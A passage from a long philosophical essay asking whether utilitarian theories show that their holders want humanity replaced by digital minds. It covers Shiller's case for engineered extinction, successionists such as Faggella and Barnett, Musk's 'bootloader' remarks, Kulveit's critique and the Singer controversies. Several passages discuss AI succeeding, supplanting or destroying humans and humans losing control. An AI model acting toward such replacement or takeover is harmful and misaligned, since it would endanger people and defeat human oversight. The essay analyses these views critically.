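Consequentialists have a different reply. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales argued that utilitarianism could be an account of what makes actions right without being a procedure for deciding what to do. An investor whose standard of success is the year's profit may still do better by following a rule against large bets than by calculating the expected profit of each one.

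Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984 with the example of Juan, whose wife Linda works in another city. When Linda is unhappy one week, Juan makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good. Railton argues that a consequentialist could want to be like Juan, who acts from love without calculating which act does the most good, because people with that character may do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate. Juan's trip may even be wrong by the consequentialist standard, although it comes from the character that a consequentialist has reason to want.

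A utilitarian can say something similar about replacement. He may accept that total wellbeing determines which actions are right and also follow a firm rule against joining any project to get rid of humanity. Brennan gives a reason for such a rule when discussing people who refuse to commit genocide to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Human reason is fallible, and someone who believes a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

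This argument is weaker for replacement than for genocide on a one-in-a-billion chance, because the probabilities involved needn't be tiny. Suppose the present human world has a value of 1, and the digital world is worth 120 if digital minds have good lives and nothing if they feel nothing. If the probability that they have good lives is *p*, the expected value of the digital world is 120*p*, which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above 1/120, or about 0.8%. A utilitarian who maximises expected wellbeing, and is 95% sure that digital minds would feel nothing, should still prefer replacement if he has to choose at once.

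His better reason for restraint is that he doesn't have to choose at once. Replacement is irreversible, and a century spent finding out whether digital minds feel anything is a small part of a future that might last for millions of years. Keeping humans alive with 1% of the energy would lower the total in the good case only from 120 to 118.8. A careful utilitarian would therefore delay and leave humans a share, although a world without them still ranks slightly higher on the total view. If he also gives some weight to other moral theories, he has another reason not to act on the total view.

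The distinction between a standard and a guide also raises a problem for the defenders. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that it might sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend in public. A utilitarian who agrees with him could always endorse the rule against replacing humans in public while privately regarding it as a rule of thumb. So it's fair to ask anyone who relies on this defence when they would stop following the rule.

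### How ethics professors behave

Researchers have measured how often people act on their moral judgements, although not in the case of replacement. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) sent a survey to 980 professors at universities in five American states and received 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents first rated various actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then answered questions about their own conduct.

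The widest disagreement was about "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork". Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to rate it as bad. Schwitzgebel and Rust then asked the respondents whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
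| Ate it at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate it, among those who rated it as bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Ate it, among those who rated it as neutral or good | 52% | 37% | 51% |
| Reported eating none in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were much more likely than people in other departments to disapprove of eating meat, but the differences in what the three groups had eaten the night before were only marginally significant. More than a quarter of the ethicists who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal. Defenders have in mind this gap between what people believe and what they do.

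But the table also shows that moral judgements predict conduct. Ethicists who disapproved of eating meat were about half as likely to have eaten it as other ethicists. Twelve people in the whole survey gave the practice the worst rating, and none of them had eaten meat at that meal. The more strongly people hold a moral conviction, the less safe it is to assume that they ignore it.

All these answers are self-reports, and some were too flattering. Of the people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when the figure should have been 14% at most. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check the answers about email because they had sent professors three messages that appeared to come from students. Of the professors with confirmed addresses who claimed to answer every student's email, only 31% had answered all three. So a professor's description of his own conduct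 is also imperfect evidence, including when he denies a vice.

Most of the ethicists (89%) rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked how much a typical professor *should* give, the ethicists who named any amount averaged 5.9%. Those who had donated in the previous year reported giving an average of 3.7%. The ethicists distinguished what would be good from what a person ought to do, and then did less than they thought people ought to. Across the whole sample, how good people thought it was to give 10% did not correlate with how much they gave. How much they thought a professor should give did correlate with it, most strongly for professors outside philosophy (0.62) and least for ethicists (0.33). The two questions used different scales, which may explain part of the contrast, but the contrast fits the idea that calling something good commits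 people to less than saying they should do it.

In the published version, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust report that ethicists did not behave significantly better than the other groups on any of the eight issues they examined. They also conclude, in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the moral attitudes they express.

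Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got almost the same results. The exception, according to Sneddon (2020), was vegetarianism, where ethicists were more likely than both other philosophers and non-philosophers to practise what they recommended.

An experiment also provides evidence that a moral argument can change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 1,332 students read and discuss either an article against eating meat or an article on charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. In the meat group, the share of meal-sized purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect. The argument may not explain the whole drop,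 since the students in the meat group could also watch a film with footage of factory farms, and all their discussion leaders were vegetarians.

These studies bear only on the last step, from endorsing something to acting on it. The ethicists who ate meat had said that doing so was bad, whereas many people whose theory implies replacement have never said that humans should be replaced. The studies don't measure how many of them think so. They do suggest that endorsing a judgement does not reliably lead to acting on it, even when that only means choosing a different meal. Acting on a judgement in favour of replacement would be much harder for anyone with children.

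### Where the defence weakens

The arguments so far count against deducing a person's aim from their theory, but the critics, in their strongest arguments, treat the theory as only one clue among several. It has some value as a clue. Suppose that one person in a hundred in a group favours replacement, and that those who favour it are five times as likely as the others to hold the total view. A group member who holds the total view then has about a 5% chance of favouring replacement. A second clue of the same strength would raise this to 20%, and a third to 56%.

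The figures are invented, but they show how a case could build up from individually weak clues. The reasoning works only if the clues are independent, and in this dispute they often aren't. A person who studies moral philosophy with utilitarians is likely to hold the total view, write about extreme cases, use "humanity" in a broad sense and have transhumanist friends, so a critic who counts these as four clues is partly counting the same fact four times.

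Pride in acting on moral theory, however, is some evidence of a person's aims. Brennan says some effective altruists have changed careers because of a philosophical argument, or give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. They can't be excused on the grounds that ethics professors seldom act on their theories. Brennan answers that these people also know when to stop. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", by which they mean refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become too strange or too terrible. Some accept the arguments about AI risk but deny that a universe can be better for having more people who are worse off. This rules out one argument for replacement, but not the one in which digital minds live as well as we do.

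Brennan admits that it's hard to find a principled point at which to stop following a theory's implications, and that people become uncomfortable when asked how they chose theirs. This admission weakens the defence, because if someone can't say why they stopped short of replacement, an outsider can't be sure that they will still stop there next year. On the other hand, the theories that effective altruists are best known for acting on have mostly led them to give things up themselves. A record of buying malaria nets is evidence that someone takes arguments seriously, but not that they would harm people because of one.

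Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, is a difficult case for this reply. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil. The condemnation is good evidence about the people who expressed it, but it is less reassuring about powerful individuals, because one person with enough money can do great damage even if the rest of the movement disapproves.

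Repeating the implication without objection is another clue, but a weak one in a single paper, because academic papers often derive a consequence and leave readers to judge it. The clue is stronger if the author returns to the subject for years, in interviews as well as journals, and never mentions a reason to resist the conclusion. If critics then ask directly and the author still offers no objection, the conventions of academic writing no longer explain the silence.

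Power makes someone's conduct more informative about whether they want humans replaced, though it doesn't make them more likely to want it. A philosopher who has done nothing to bring replacement about may lack the means. The head of a large AI company has more of the means, so both action and restraint are better evidence of what that person wants. It also matters more what a powerful person wants. A 5% chance that a chief executive favours replacement is a good reason to ask questions and to want outside control over the company, but not to announce that the chief executive favours it.

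### Evidence that would justify the inference

A critic who wants to move from the theory to the aim needs different evidence at each step.

| Step | Evidence that a person has taken it |
|---|---|
| From holding the theory to believing that it implies replacement | The person publishes the derivation, or accepts it when a critic sets it out |
| From believing this to endorsing replacement | The person affirms the premises as true of the actual world, rejects side constraints, and says without any "if" that humans should make way |
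| From endorsing replacement to aiming at it | The person spends money, work or influence in ways that make sense only if replacement is the goal or a means to it |

Statements are usually enough to establish the first two steps, if the critic quotes them with their conditions. The last step requires evidence from conduct, and most conduct has several possible explanations. Someone may build advanced AI for money or fame, or to cure diseases. They may even expect that humans will not survive it, but whether foreseeing an outcome amounts to wanting it is a separate question. If someone campaigned against legal protections for humans while agreeing that those protections would barely burden digital minds, it would be much harder to attribute the campaign to a motive other than wanting humans replaced.

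Since leaving humans a share would sacrifice so little, critics could also ask anyone they suspect whether humans should keep 1% of the energy if digital minds could have the other 99%. A person who says yes accepts a total about 1% lower, which the impartial total view forbids, so that theory alone does not determine what they want. A person who says no, and means it about the actual world, has endorsed replacement even where coexistence would sacrifice almost nothing.

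## Open advocates of replacement, and opponents who allege no hidden aim

Derek Shiller argued for replacement in writing, so nobody needs to infer the view from his moral theory. In the abstract of *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics* in 2017, he wrote that "we should engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. He later worked on digital minds at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His case is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the claim that philosophers derive such conclusions only to test a principle.

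### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the failings that evolution gave us, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing could satisfy. His argument then has five premises:

1. Human lives are a long way from being as good as lives can be.
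2. We will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives are much closer to the best possible.
3. The land, energy, materials and effort that support humans would do more good if they supported these creatures.
4. Making the change would cost us comparatively little.
5. When we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if that changes who they will be.

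He concludes that once we can make such creatures, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and give them the resources.

Shiller calls the fifth premise the Future Beneficence Principle and supports it with the example of climate change. Suppose we keep burning fuel because it makes us richer. Our choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the warming a century later would never have been born if we had stopped. They can't complain that we made them worse off, but most people think we should have stopped anyway. If they are right, we have a reason to care how well off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for our own convenience, we must also have reason to choose a better-off one when doing so requires little sacrifice.

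Shiller argues that even if harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, this distinction means little when our choice determines who exists. No particular person does better on one path than on the other, so we can only choose between more wellbeing and less.

But the climate example may show only that we owe whoever comes after us a decent life, which a ruined climate would deny them. If so, a generation that leaves healthy human descendants in a liveable world has done its duty, even if it could have left happier beings instead, and the argument fails. Shiller appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents choosing among possible children should select the one with the best expected life. Someone who finds that principle too demanding for parents has little reason to accept it for a species.

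Unlike the 120-to-1 calculation, Shiller's argument does not depend on the impartial total view. If humans have a wellbeing of 10 and the artificial creatures have 30, replacement raises the average as well as the total. Shiller deliberately offers no theory of why we have obligations to the future, so a reader can't avoid his conclusion just by rejecting the total view.

Shiller suggests that humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. His proposal doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't call for anyone's suicide or claim that anyone should stop people from having natural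 children.

With these exclusions, "engineering" our extinction amounts to persuasion. One community that kept having children would keep the species going, and Shiller gives nobody the right to stop that community. He also leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, saying only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

The premise about the loss to our generation can also be challenged. Many people badly want children and grandchildren, and would lose a great deal by going without them. Shiller could reply that the benefits would continue for every later generation, so any loss to ours is comparatively small. But a loss that is small only compared with an endless utopia could still be ruinous for the people who bear it, and Shiller accepts that his principle supports the thesis only if extinction is possible "in relative comfort".

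Shiller considers three objections to his proposal. The first is that imperfection gives life depth, and he replies that we could design artificial creatures with whatever imperfections do them good. The second is that we could instead improve humans through medicine. He thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, but adds that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal.

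Even Shiller would keep some humans if diversity gave us a reason to, though he thinks only "in trivial numbers". The outcome would then technically be coexistence, but on very unequal terms.

Near the end, Shiller writes that readers may take his central argument as a reductio, which refutes a set of assumptions by deriving something unacceptable from them. Defenders say philosophers use such arguments in this way. But Shiller offers the reductio to sceptics, and then finds fault with each way they might reject the assumptions. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine has a mind, but warns that later discoveries could remove the doubt. He considers it extreme to hold that we owe future generations little. In his last sentence, he says we "must merely have the grace to step out of the way".

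In 2017, Shiller endorsed replacement on condition that the technology worked and the change was peaceful, which puts him on the third rung of the ladder from implication to aim. His later job studying digital minds is not evidence for the fourth. Someone might do that work to bring replacement about, to find out whether digital minds could have wellbeing at all, or because they had come to doubt the argument. The 2017 paper also can't establish what Shiller thinks today.

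### Handing over control and speeding up

Daniel Faggella wants AI researchers to create a "worthy successor", which Vox's Sigal Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, describes as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Faggella is less polite than Shiller about the humans who would step aside. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes his remark that "dumb apes forever" would be "a dumbass ending for earth life", and his description of a being "above man as man is above rodents".

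People can give up control without dying out, as a monarch can abdicate and live on for decades. Faggella's remark about apes shows that he doesn't want humans to be the highest form of life permanently, but it is much weaker evidence of whether he wants any humans to remain. The comparison with rodents is more worrying, because humans don't treat rodents well.

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, instead asks people to stop delaying AI. Many effective altruists support delay because they think extinction would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, so even a slight reduction in the risk is worth years of waiting. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But he argues that if AIs replaced us, they could build their own civilisation, and a utilitarian who weighs everyone's wellbeing equally has no reason in principle to prefer a human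 one. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

Barnett grants that a utilitarian could support delay for other reasons, for instance because the AIs might lack consciousness or cause immense suffering. He also says that the death of everyone now alive would be a moral disaster. But delay also has a downside for living people, because advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing in time to save many of them. He gives 50% as an example of an extinction risk high enough to justify delay, and 15% as a level below which people would do better to accelerate.

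A reader objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. Barnett replied that it could turn out to be worth far more or far less, and that we should suspend judgement. His reply doesn't support acceleration, because such uncertainty is a reason to wait, as it was for the careful utilitarian. Barnett has to weigh that reason against the lives that faster progress might save.

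Barnett accepts some risk of replacement for other benefits, and he denies that replacement would be worse from an impartial point of view. He doesn't say anyone should bring it about, so he doesn't reach the third rung.

Barnett's diagnosis also conflicts with Torres's. Torres thinks that longtermists favour replacement and that their theory explains why. Barnett sees people in the same movement campaigning to prevent replacement, even though their theory should make them indifferent between humans and equally happy AIs. If Barnett is right, their theory is poor evidence of what they want. Torres could reply, as with Yudkowsky, that these people object only to the wrong kind of successor.

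### Elon Musk and the bootloader

Elon Musk has never set out his view of replacement in an argument like Shiller's, and people have tried to infer it from a single post. He first used the bootloader image as a warning. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes the start of his post of 3 August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". In the Spanish translation in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015), Musk goes on to say that this is unfortunately more and more probable. In 2015 Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. But by October 2026, Musk was writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader.

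Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) counts Musk as a supporter of successionism. It offers "a rough translation" in which humanity fulfils its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all" on its way to colonising the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about AI safety.

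Musk's bootloader metaphor leaves the fate of humans open, because a computer's bootloader hands over to the main software but stays on the machine for the next startup. He doesn't mention trampling, but the post isn't reassuring either, because he describes a success for humanity that doesn't include human survival. He could also have meant it as a consolation, that if we do turn out to be only a bootloader, we will at least have started something great.

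Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from an interview earlier in the year that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive" as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is Mowshowitz's summary, but it predates the October post and so was not influenced by it.

Later in October, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, he added that he hoped the AI would be nice to us. This was a prediction about control, and his hope assumes that humans would still exist.

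In an interview for the magazine Tablet on 1 December, Musk came close to endorsing coexistence. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* quotes him as wanting a future in which both humanity and AI develop. Al Bayan's *تحذير خطير من إيلون ماسك* reports that he also listed three threats to civilisation in the same interview: a great natural disaster, a nuclear war, and a superintelligence that destroys all or most humans.

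By early December he had also condemned what he called the "extinctionist mindset". The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty describes an interview clip in which he said that some people think the Earth would be better off without humans, and that they have an organised community with a leader. He called their philosophy mistaken and said that a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without. The newspaper notes that he offered no evidence about the community's size or structure.

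This condemnation is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because Musk was talking about people who want humans gone for the planet's sake, and someone can reject their view while welcoming artificial successors. His remark that the universe is more interesting with humans in it bears more directly on replacement, since it would also apply to a universe full of AIs.

None of these statements deserves much weight alone. Mowshowitz calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" who often says things that are plainly false, and Mother Jones notes that lawyers for his car company, Tesla, have defended his exaggerations as "corporate puffery". That is as much a reason to discount the post as the reassurances. His conduct doesn't settle the question either. He is planning a huge chip factory in Texas, but it will supply cars and humanoid robots as well as his AI company, and someone who cared only about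 profit might build it too. Together, his statements suggest that he would see some success in an AI that outlived us but would prefer humans to survive, so they don't support the claim that he aims to replace us.

### Opponents who take successionists at their word

Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but he doesn't accuse their supporters of concealing a plan. He tries to explain why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true. He writes that most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that we would probably not stay in control of minds far more powerful than ours, yet they are working to make such minds arrive sooner. This conflict is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. He also mentions other sources of discomfort, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe and the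 wish to be on the winning side.

People are likely to take up a belief that relieves this discomfort. Ideally, it would let a builder think that his work is heroic, that history is on his side and that the future will be good. Many builders tell themselves that it's better if the good guys develop the technology, or that the risk isn't very high. Successionism goes further by holding that AI deserves to inherit the world, so that even the outcome the builder feared counts as a success. Kulveit considers this response less common than the others, but unsurprising.

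Kulveit also thinks that successionists can build their view from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism and speciesism, and the thought that AIs are our children. They can also say that the change is inevitable. As an example of this claim, he cites an essay in which Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that our only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it.

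Critics such as Torres propose that people build AI because they want a posthuman future. Kulveit suggests that people may start building it for other reasons and come to accept replacement later. Researchers could test this by finding out when individual developers adopted the view. If Kulveit is right, many should have done so after they began the work, and the view should be most common among those closest to it. Musk fits this pattern, since he posted his worried remark in 2014 and the cheerful one after he had built up an AI company, but one man's posts are weak evidence. The account explains Shiller less well, because he reached his conclusion through the ethics of having children.

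One commenter complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several different examples. The complaint is fair, because a comforting belief can still be true.

Kulveit lists some direct objections in an appendix. He allows that humanity might one day choose to hand over the world, but thinks we should first become much wiser, individually and together. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally, so his opposition doesn't depend on dismissing digital minds.

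Samuel questions the claim that AI would be more valuable than humans, because she thinks that things are always valuable to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. She grants that nobody can expect humans to look the same in a million years, and that traditional humanism has no good answer about which changes to accept. Her argument, like the person-affecting reply to the 120-to-1 calculation, becomes weaker once digital minds exist, because their lives may be valuable to them in the same way.

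The AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes more than either of them. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she accepts that utilitarianism implies we should be content for an AI to replace us if it maximised value. She also agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She doesn't think strangers should prefer her family too, but she expects most people to want their own descendants to exist.

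Shiller regards attachments like this as biases, and compares favouring our species with favouring our sex or race. A commenter on Panickssery's post objected that we also have an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose us, and that we rightly resist it. But parents can favour their own children without thinking that other children matter less. Most of us don't ask them to stop, though we expect them not to harm other children for the benefit of their own. By the same standard, Panickssery's preference would justify humans in continuing to have children rather than making artificial creatures, but not in mistreating digital minds that already existed.

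Her position is also relevant to Shiller's premise that we would lose little from the change. If most people care about having human descendants as much as she does, even a gentle, voluntary decline would deprive them of something they value highly.

### What open advocacy proves about other people

Shiller endorsed replacement in a paper and later worked on digital minds, so critics did not invent the view. That doesn't show that his colleagues share it. Someone can agree with Shiller that artificial minds could have excellent lives and that we have obligations to future generations, but reject his conclusion because the change would harm living people too much. Barnett agrees that an AI civilisation could be worth as much as ours, but still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened.

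Shiller's case also gives little reason to think that academics must hide such a view, since he published his under his own name in an established journal and went on to work in the field. The symposium fits this less well, because Samuel was allowed to name only the keynote speakers, which suggests that some attendees did not want their presence made public. But the rule would have protected a curious visitor as well as a committed successionist, so we can't infer from it how many of either attended.

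Panickssery has claimed that a large fraction of the AI safety community would rather have a sufficiently aligned AI replace humanity than see our descendants spread more slowly through space. A commenter denied this, and only a good survey could settle the disagreement. If Panickssery is right, though, many of these people must be willing to admit their view to a known opponent of it, so it is hard to call the view a secret.

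## The same inference in earlier disputes in ethics

Long before anyone wrote about digital minds, philosophers derived the end of humanity from moral theories, and other people drew conclusions about those philosophers. For each of these disputes, we can ask whether the theory implied the shocking result, whether its holder accepted that result, whether they tried to bring it about, and how others responded.

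### A painless end to suffering

The philosopher of science Karl Popper suggested that ethics would be clearer if we demanded the least amount of avoidable suffering for everyone instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would therefore have to use it. Smart thought using the weapon would obviously be wicked, so the principle must be wrong.

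The principle does seem to imply this, but Popper never accepted the result and didn't hold the theory in the form that leads to it. Smart admitted that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, who had two other principles, one in favour of tolerating the tolerant and one against tyranny. Blowing up the world without people's consent would surely be tyranny. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it causes misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion. His answer concerns how a consistent negative utilitarian, for whom only suffering counts, ought to think about tyranny, and Popper could have replied that he objected to tyranny for its own sake. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should prevent us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense.

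Neither brother suggested that Popper wanted everyone dead. Knutsson (2019) points out in *The world destruction argument* that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had used the same argument three years earlier against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. Since the view was his own, Hedenius was not using the argument to accuse its holder of wanting to destroy the world.

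Later philosophers were less careful with their wording. Knutsson quotes Toby Ord, a prominent longtermist, who wrote in 2013 that a "thorough going Negative Utilitarian" would support destroying the world, even by violent means. Knutsson complains that such wording portrays the negative utilitarian as "a dangerous fanatic". Ord's sentence may be true of an imaginary person who applies the theory without exception, but readers can easily take it as a description of real people who think suffering matters most.

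Even the imaginary person would have reasons to hesitate. Knutsson notes that if only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals and nobody left to help them. If all the animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. People who care about suffering also need the cooperation of people who don't share their theory, and would lose it by threatening to kill everyone. So whether negative utilitarianism recommends destroying the world depends on what would happen afterward, just as the 120-to-1 calculation depends on facts about energy and machine consciousness.

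### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson mainly argues that ordinary utilitarians, who seek the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, have the same problem. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every human and replace us with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. If the total would be even slightly higher afterwards, ordinary utilitarianism implies that killing everyone is right.

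Some invented numbers show how the two theories diverge.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans carry on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Machines replace humans | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Nobody is left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary utilitarian who could choose any of these futures should choose the machines, and a negative utilitarian should choose the empty world. If the empty world is not an option, the negative utilitarian should choose the humans, because the machines would suffer more in total. Negative utilitarianism would then forbid the killing, even though it has the more sinister reputation of the two theories.

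Dale Jamieson described the replacement argument in 1984. According to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned it since, although they have kept citing the argument about destroying the world. Knutsson revived it to challenge people who reject negative utilitarianism for its bloodthirsty implications and then adopt ordinary utilitarianism. He didn't claim that ordinary utilitarians want to kill anyone.

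At least one utilitarian has endorsed replacing humans, on the condition that we could do it well. In a passage that Knutsson translates, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö says that if we could replace humans with beings who are wiser, more peaceful and much better off, it is clear that we should step down in their favour. He expects genetically improved beings to come first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson, who opposes Tännsjö's theory, adds that, to his knowledge, Tännsjö has not written in favour of killing humans in order to replace them, and may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind.

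Defenders of ordinary utilitarianism mostly reply that killing everyone would never be the best choice in practice, or that good utilitarians would develop characters that made them incapable of it. Knutsson partly agrees with the first reply. Advanced AI might make it more feasible to replace humanity than to wipe it out and leave nothing behind, but an AI that killed everyone might go wrong and lose a vast amount of future wellbeing. So he finds it plausible that a utilitarian should prefer a careful, peaceful approach. But he thinks somebody might one day be confident enough in an AI that killing everyone would be the best choice.

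He finds the reply about character less convincing, because the best character for one person may not be the best for another. Even if most people should be incapable of mass murder, utilitarianism might recommend that a president, dictator or corporate leader be prepared to commit it when enough wellbeing is at stake. This is a serious problem for any utilitarian who offers their good character as a guarantee, especially one with power.

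In an online discussion of Knutsson's paper, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), one commenter called a utilitarian who goes ahead with the replacement "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident". The commenter thought that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to abstaining. Knutsson replied with the example of a totalitarian leader who could kill and replace everyone, perhaps sparing a few like-minded allies. We can't infer from one comment how most utilitarians feel, but this commenter took the theory seriously and was appalled by the act.

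Some philosophers respond by changing the theory. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry hopes that a wider set of values will stop negative utilitarianism from recommending that anyone end the lives of people who suffer. It would be perverse to accuse him of wanting these deaths when he changed his theory to rule them out.

### Peter Singer and replaceable infants

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer did accept the conclusion that shocked people, though his argument about replacement began with animals. *Taking Life* (Singer, 2011) discusses Leslie Stephen's 1896 remark that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since there would be far fewer pigs without it. If a pig has a pleasant life, dies painlessly and makes way for another equally happy pig, total happiness stays the same. On this view, an animal with no sense of its own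 future is replaceable.

Critics object that a theory with this implication treats individuals as containers for happiness. When the farmer kills the first pig, that pig loses the rest of its life and gains nothing from the birth of the second. A utilitarian can reply that an animal with no idea of the future has no wish to go on living, so killing it frustrates no such wish. Critics say that a future can be good for a creature that has never thought about it.

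Singer applied the argument to newborn babies, who don't think about their futures either. In *Practical Ethics* he discusses a baby with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly. He grants that such a life is usually worth living. But suppose the parents will have another child only if this one dies, and the second child would probably have a happier life. If we value the first life at 60 and the second at 80, killing the first baby raises the total from 60 to 80. Singer concluded that on the total view, killing the baby would be right, provided it had no bad effects on anyone else. If the parents would have had the second child anyway, killing the first would lower the total from 140 to 80, and the argument fails.

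Singer gave much more protection to persons, meaning beings who are aware of existing over time and can want things for the future. Nearly every human past infancy is a person in this sense. So his argument about infants doesn't extend easily to replacing humanity, although the total view by itself makes no exception for persons.

Singer also wanted a change in practice. The Institute for Social Ecology quotes the opening of *Should the Baby Live?*, his 1985 book with his colleague Helga Kuhse, as claiming that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Singer told Big Think that the work began when a doctor asked whether it was justifiable to let certain severely ill infants die. He and Kuhse thought parents and doctors could reasonably decide that such an infant should not live, but that letting the infant die slowly and painfully was then hard to defend. In BioEdge's *Peter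 Singer*, he says that these decisions belong to parents, in consultation with doctors, and "never the state".

In the same interview, Singer says that "all" he claims about severely disabled babies is that parents may end a life so miserable that it isn't worth living. The argument in his book is broader, because it includes infants with haemophilia, and he had granted that most people with haemophilia have lives worth living. The Institute for Social Ecology correctly points out that in many of the cases he discusses, the infant does not suffer greatly. Anyone who knew Singer only from the interview would underestimate how far his theory goes, though he had already published the broader argument.

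### The protests in Germany

In 1989 Singer accepted an invitation to a symposium on bioengineering and intellectual disability in Germany, and another to lecture in Dortmund on whether severely disabled newborns have a right to life. Singer (2021) recalls in *Are There Limits to Free Speech?* that the organisers withdrew both invitations after protests. When he spoke in Saarbrücken instead, much of the audience tried to shout him down. The chairman invited a protester onto the stage to explain why Singer shouldn't speak, and then let Singer reply. Singer's Jewish parents had fled Austria after the Nazis arrived in 1938, and three of his grandparents died in the Holocaust. Some of the protesters had expected a far-right speaker, and were surprised to learn about his parents and that he was a left-wing defender of animals.

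The protests against Singer continued for years. History Today's *Return to the Planet of the Apes?* describes how protesters repeatedly disrupted a German university course based on his *Practical Ethics* until the university cancelled it. Mauron (1991), in *Academic Freedom in German-speaking Countries*, reported that demonstrators in Zurich had shouted Singer down, but that he was still able to hold a serious discussion with invited scholars behind closed doors. Singer says someone in Zurich also attacked him on stage and smashed his glasses.

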